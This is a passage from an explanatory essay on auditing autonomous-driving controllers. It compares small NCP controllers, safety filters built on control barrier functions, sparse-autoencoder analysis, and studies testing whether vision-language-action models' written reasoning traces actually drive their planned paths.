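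Extending the method to a car in traffic would be difficult. The generator would have to draw cyclists, lorries and roadworks, and each additional quantity would multiply the number of cells. A controller with memory would multiply it further. The aircraft's controller has no memory, so the aircraft's position and heading are enough to describe the situation, but an NCP adds 19 neuron states. If the program distinguished only a high and a low value for each, it would need 16,384 × 2¹⁹, or about 8.6 billion cells. For the 64-neuron LSTM, which stores 128 numbers, the figure would be about 6 × 10⁴². The NCP would need far fewer cells than the LSTM, but 8.6 billion is still a lot, and that figure is for a road without any other vehicles.

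### Correcting the command instead

An engineer can also leave the network unverified and check each command before the car executes it. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety filter of this kind that developers can attach to any neural controller and train with it.

The filter relies on a control barrier function, which is a number h that is positive or zero as long as the car is safe. If a car has to stay at least 10 metres from a stationary obstacle, h could be the distance d minus 10. The filter allows a command only if h doesn't shrink too fast:

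dh/dt ≥ −k·h

where k is a positive number. If the command is the car's speed v, driving straight at the obstacle reduces h by v metres per second, so the rule becomes v ≤ k·(d − 10). With k = 0.5 and a distance of 30 metres, the highest permitted speed is 10 metres per second. If the network asks for 14, the filter returns 10, which is the closest permitted value. At 12 metres the limit is 1 metre per second. As the car approaches, the limit falls towards zero, so the car never gets closer than 10 metres.

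Real cars can't change speed instantly, so the actual method uses a more complicated version of the rule for commands that affect acceleration. Filters like this are often too cautious. BarrierNet reduces this problem by learning how strict the rule should be in different surroundings, which in the example would mean adjusting k. Xiao and colleagues tested it on simulated tasks such as merging into traffic. *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2022) extends the design to controllers that use camera images.

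The guarantee depends on the measured distance being correct. If the perception system reports 30 metres when the obstacle is 15 metres away, the filter permits 10 metres per second, although the correct limit is 2.5. If the system misses the obstacle, the filter applies no limit. An engineer who knows that the error never exceeds 3 metres can subtract 3 from every measurement, but that bound is again a claim about all possible images. The guarantee also requires that the car respond as the filter's equations predict, which it may not do on ice, and that the brakes be strong enough to carry out the corrected command.

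A filter helps an audit because its rule is short and readable, and the car can record each time the filter changes a command. But a filter works with a network of any size, so it gives little reason to prefer small ones.

### What a proof about 19 neurons would establish

The control circuit of an NCP is small enough that reachability analysis might succeed. An engineer could try to prove, for instance, that as long as the 32 features from the head stay within certain ranges, the command never exceeds 0.02 per metre and never changes by more than 0.002 per metre between two frames. Such a proof would rule out sudden swerves, including any caused by combinations of features and neuron states that never came up in testing.

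However, a line of code that cuts off every command at those limits would guarantee the same thing for an LSTM or a network with a billion parameters. A proof is more valuable for claims that such a limit can't enforce, such as that the car steers right whenever it is too far left. To state this claim about the control circuit, the engineer has to specify which values of the 32 unnamed features mean "too far left". Katz and colleagues avoided this problem by working with positions and headings, and a control tree with named measurements avoids it too.

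A complete proof about the circuit would still hold if the convolutional head missed a tyre and the car drove into it. A developer could include the proof in a safety case as evidence that one component behaves as intended, but would need other evidence that the head's features reflect what is on the road. That evidence has to come from the head itself, which receives the images nobody knows how to define.

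## How large driving models are audited, and how small ones compare

A large driving model poses the same problem as the NCP's convolutional head, on a much larger scale. But developers can make such a model produce readable results before it chooses a path, analyse its internal features, or train it to write down its reasons. If these methods work well, a 19-neuron control circuit offers an auditor little extra.

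### Readable results inside an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model can output a list of detected objects and their predicted paths, but its driving may not depend on that list. To find out, an auditor can delete a cyclist from the list and rerun the rest of the model. If the planner doesn't use the list, the planned path won't change.

Cost maps, which Mirzaie and Rosenhahn mention among the existing methods, are better evidence because the model uses them to choose its path. The map assigns a predicted cost to every place on the road at each future moment, and the model ranks candidate paths by their cost. The map can therefore show that the model rejected a path because it crossed a high-cost area, but not whether the cost was high because of a cyclist or a shadow.

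*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that outputs both a driving action and a reason for it. The network first calculates probabilities for four actions, such as stopping or turning left. A second part of the network uses these probabilities to select from 21 possible reasons. The researchers score both the actions and the reasons against human labels.

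However, the network selects the reason after the action, so the reason can't have caused it. A match with human labels doesn't show what caused the action either. Suppose a car stops at a red light behind another car. A network that responds only to the other car would still get full marks for giving "traffic light" as the reason, but it might drive through the next red light if no car was waiting there.

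### Cars ahead and traffic lights

Motzkus and Bernhard found a milder form of this confusion inside GTRS, an end-to-end model that scores many candidate paths. It has separate outputs for collisions, progress, traffic lights and other aspects of driving. Just before scoring, it represents each path and its surroundings as a list of numbers, each of which can mix several features.

Suppose the list has only two numbers. A car ahead adds (1, 0), a yellow road marking adds (0, 1) and a wet road adds (0.7, 0.7). The list (0.7, 0.7) could then stand for a wet road, or for a car ahead and a yellow marking, each at 0.7 strength. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds each list from only a few of them. It would use the wet road feature here, because that takes one feature instead of two.

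Motzkus and Bernhard's autoencoder had 256 features, up to 64 of which could be active at once. They named features by looking at the scenes that activated them most. To measure a feature's influence, they set the feature to its average value and recalculated the model's scores, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense.

The features for a car ahead influenced every score, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the model learned this from recordings in which a car close ahead was often waiting at a junction. In another model, iPad, removing the rear camera's images didn't change the features, so the model had apparently learned to do without that camera. Neither finding would be obvious from a driving score.

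They also used the analysis to change how GTRS drives. Switching off three features whose influence looked suspicious raised the overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593 and the score for staying on the drivable area from 0.746 to 0.875. The progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the model was also driving more cautiously. Part of the overall gain only made up for the drop caused by adding the autoencoder, since GTRS had scored 0.524 without it.

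Engineers can therefore find and change specific influences in a large model without retraining it. But Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally infeasible to give every feature a clear meaning, and their dictionary describes only one stage of the model. If an earlier stage has discarded the information about a cyclist, engineers may find no cyclist feature at the stage the dictionary describes.

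### Changing the written reason

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) output written explanations for their driving decisions, which seems to make this analysis unnecessary. For example, NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, a model with 10 billion parameters, outputs a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. It also outputs a reasoning trace, which might give a braking vehicle ahead as the reason to slow down.

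A trace is plausible if it sounds like a good reason for the path, and faithful if it reflects what produced the path. A trace can be plausible without being faithful. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some models derive the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path explicitly depend on the text. For example, the trace may correctly mention that the vehicle ahead is braking, but the model may be slowing for some other reason.

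One way to test whether the path depends on the trace is to change only the trace. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four VLAs in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They deleted each trace or rewrote its decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved on average. Because even harmless rewording can move the path, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras.

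The table gives results in metres for three of the models on the same set of real driving scenes. The last column covers only unedited traces with a stated move to the left or right, and shows how often the path ended on that side.

| Model | Trace deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path ended on stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
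| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's paths usually agree with its statements, but deleting the text changed the paths much more than rewriting the decision did. An auditor who checked only for agreement would overestimate how much the stated reasons affect the paths.

Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of R1, responds more to the meaning of its trace than R1 does, but rewriting the decision still moved its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Less than half of its paths ended on the side stated in the decision. That test may be too strict, because a car that moves left within its lane on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it started.

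Manalu and colleagues also edited objects out of the camera images. When they removed an object named in a trace, the new trace no longer included it, which suggests that the traces do depend on the scene. But the new path didn't always match the new trace.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Uber, tested three models in the CARLA simulator. The team repeatedly gave Alpamayo 1.5 a false reasoning trace that described a car when the road was empty. At each step, this shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.39 metres on average. When the model controlled the car, the effect accumulated, and after 5.9 seconds the car had travelled 20 metres less than normal.

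Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace strong, while Manalu and colleagues call the coupling between reasoning and action weak. The results are compatible, because an effect can be small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras and still slow a car considerably when it recurs at every step. The simulated images also differed from the real ones Alpamayo was trained on, so Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds.

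They found no such effect of meaning in ORION, another VLA. A trace that had made it brake shortened its planned distance over three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened the distance by 0.43 metres, and repetitions of the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

*ORION* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, claimed "surprising interpretability" for it and showed examples in which the stated reasons matched the driving. In the Uber tests, ORION's actions also agreed with its traces more often than Alpamayo's did. But this agreement is weak evidence that the traces cause the actions, because scrambled words have the same effect.

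An auditor might question a model about a scene instead of relying on its trace. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if a green light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered better didn't predict paths more accurately, although a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed with so few models. Good answers are therefore weak evidence of how a model will drive.

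### Traces in fog and noise

An unfaithful trace could still be a useful warning if it tends to change when the path goes wrong. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this in *Lost in Fog* by running Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, each with clean images and with eight disturbances: four levels of noise, two levels of fog, and images that were too dark or too bright.

When the trace stayed the same, the average path deviation was 4.1 metres. When it changed by even one word, the average was 21.8 metres. These figures look alarming, but they aren't the distance between the car's two positions. The measure combines the distances d at all 64 points of the path:

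deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

If every point moves by the same distance, the deviation is √64 = 8 times that distance, so the two averages correspond to shifts of about 0.5 and 2.7 metres per point. Priyadershi and Frtunikj count a deviation above 5 metres as unsafe and describe it as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed, but by their formula a 5-metre deviation can mean a shift of only 0.6 metres per point.

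The trace changed in 65 per cent of these larger deviations and, as a false alarm, in 10 per cent of the other cases. With the strongest noise, false alarms rose to 27 per cent. A changed trace is therefore a useful but unreliable warning, and detecting the change requires a trace from clean images, which a car in real fog doesn't have. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines a check that compares the trace with the path instead. This comparison is difficult because the trace often refers to things in the scene, while the path is only a list of coordinates.

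Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the link between trace and path is a correlation, since fog could make both worse independently. They also found that path errors were about 12 per cent lower when the model wrote a trace than when they limited its output to a single token, a small piece of text. This suggests that writing a trace helps, though not necessarily because of what the words mean.

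### Three methods on the same clips

Priyadershi and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation on one NVIDIA VLA. They used 1,996 clips, both undisturbed and with seven types of disturbance at several strengths, for a total of 79,840 cases. Because they added the disturbances themselves, they knew the true cause of each change in the path.

The first method was SHAP, the feature ranking described earlier. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how far the path would deviate, then ranked features by their contribution to its predictions. That model explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in deviations, so the ranking had a weak basis. In a group of cases where the path changed but the trace didn't, the ranking placed the actual disturbance among the top five features 53 per cent of the time.

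They also fitted a structural causal model. The fitting procedure tests whether two quantities are still related after accounting for others, and draws no arrow between them if the evidence is too weak. In all ten repetitions with different parts of the data, the graph connected brightness, darkness and random noise to path deviation. It missed fog, motion blur, rain and blocked sensors, although fog appeared under a less strict threshold.

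A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found that all seven types affect the path, including the missing four. Priyadershi and colleagues explain that the three types still missing at the looser threshold had smaller effects and appeared in few cases, which made them hard for the statistical test to detect. An investigator who took a missing arrow as proof that a disturbance had no effect would therefore have ruled out several real causes.

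The third method was the reasoning trace, in which the stated action changed in 10 per cent of cases with motion blur and 21 per cent with added brightness. The researchers also tried to identify the disturbance from its later effects on the model, as an investigator might have to do after a crash. They were right 30.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had always named the most common type (30.8 per cent).

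### An unchanged reason at a stop signal

In one clip, the car approaches a stop signal at low speed. When the researchers brightened the images, the trace didn't change, but the planned path deviated by 32.37 metres, more than twice the threshold for the largest quarter of deviations (14.76 metres).

If this is the same 64-point measure as in *Lost in Fog*, the car wouldn't have ended up 32 metres away. If every point shifted equally, each would move about 4 metres. If the gap between the two paths grew steadily from zero, it would reach about 7 metres after 6.4 seconds. That could still be enough to make the car stop inside a junction instead of before it, though the figure alone doesn't give the direction of the change.

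None of the three methods identified the brightness as the cause. SHAP ranked it eighth, and four of its top five features described the shape of the path, which was what needed explaining. The causal model had the disturbance in its input data, but its analysis pointed to a later effect. Nothing in the trace showed that the path had changed.

However, the researchers chose this case from "silent failures", which they define as cases where the trace is unchanged but the end of the path shifts by more than one metre. These cases all have unchanged traces by definition, so they can't show how often traces miss a problem. To measure this, the researchers looked at all 19,461 disturbed cases with deviations in the largest quarter, whether or not the trace changed. The trace changed in 48.4 per cent of them, so it gave no warning in slightly more than half.

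A replay would have been more informative here. An investigator with the recording could darken the images step by step, rerun the model each time, and see when the path returned to normal. This uses the same principle as the simple comparison that detected all seven disturbances, and it doesn't depend on the size of the model.

### Small and large controllers on the same points

The table compares the NCP system from 2020 with Alpamayo R1.

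| | NCP system | Alpamayo R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving tasks tested | Keeping to a private road at 10 mph | Following vehicles, junctions, signals, overtaking and turns, on recordings |
| Possible evidence after an error | Images, 32 unnamed features, 19 neuron states, steering command | Images, internal activity, planned path, written reason |
| Parameters | 80,485 | 10 billion |
| Equipment for a replay | A laptop | A data-centre graphics processor, at 8 to 15 seconds per run |

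The large model's main advantage is the range of tasks it can handle. The NCP is easier to inspect, but none of these studies showed that it could drive at a busy junction, so an auditor can't choose it there for that reason.

An investigator could replay an incident in a reasonable time with either a large model or an NCP. If a model plans ten times a second, a six-second incident requires 60 runs, which take 8 to 15 minutes with Alpamayo R1. But for a large model, the investigator would usually need access to the company's model and suitable hardware, whereas the developer of an NCP could send the model file.

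The difference is much larger when an investigator tests the internal parts by removing them in pairs. The NCP has 153 pairs of neurons, while the dictionary for GTRS, which covers only one stage of that model, has 32,640 pairs of features. Editing a large model's input also takes work. Manalu and colleagues reviewed 1,332 outlines by hand to remove 157 objects from Alpamayo 1.5's camera images.

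A written reason can still give an investigator a place to start. If the trace lists a pedestrian as the reason the car stopped, the investigator can erase the pedestrian and run the model again. The NCP's 32 features don't provide as specific a lead. Traces are therefore useful as hypotheses if the investigator tests them before accepting them as explanations.

The small controller is easier to examine thoroughly, but only for a narrow task and only in the part of the system after the head. It is also unclear whether any production vehicle uses an NCP or another liquid controller. The driving studies described earlier were all research tests, and because companies keep the details of their driving systems secret, a lack of published examples wouldn't prove that no production vehicle uses one.

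### A small controller behind a large perception system

A designer could also combine a large network that perceives the surroundings with a small controller that decides what to do. The perception network might output the positions and speeds of other road users, the edges of the lane and the colour of the traffic light. An NCP or a control tree would turn these into commands.

As in other modular systems, the log would help locate a fault. If it lists a cyclist and the car didn't brake, the investigator can test all the controller's neurons. If it lists no cyclist, the investigator has to examine the perception network, using the same imperfect methods as for any large model.

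Designers also have to decide which part of the system predicts how other road users will move. In the Phoenix collisions, Waymo's software wrongly predicted the motion of a towed pickup. A 19-neuron controller has little capacity to predict the movements of ten road users, so a designer would probably leave that task to the large network. In a similar collision, the log would then contain the wrong prediction but not the reason for it, and the small controller would have responded correctly to that prediction.

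The list passed to the controller can also leave out something important, such as a police officer's hand signals. The controller then can't respond to them, and no test of its neurons will reveal the omission. Adding more entries makes the controller larger and harder to inspect. Passing unnamed features instead avoids the need to choose entries, but then the log can't show whether perception or control was at fault.
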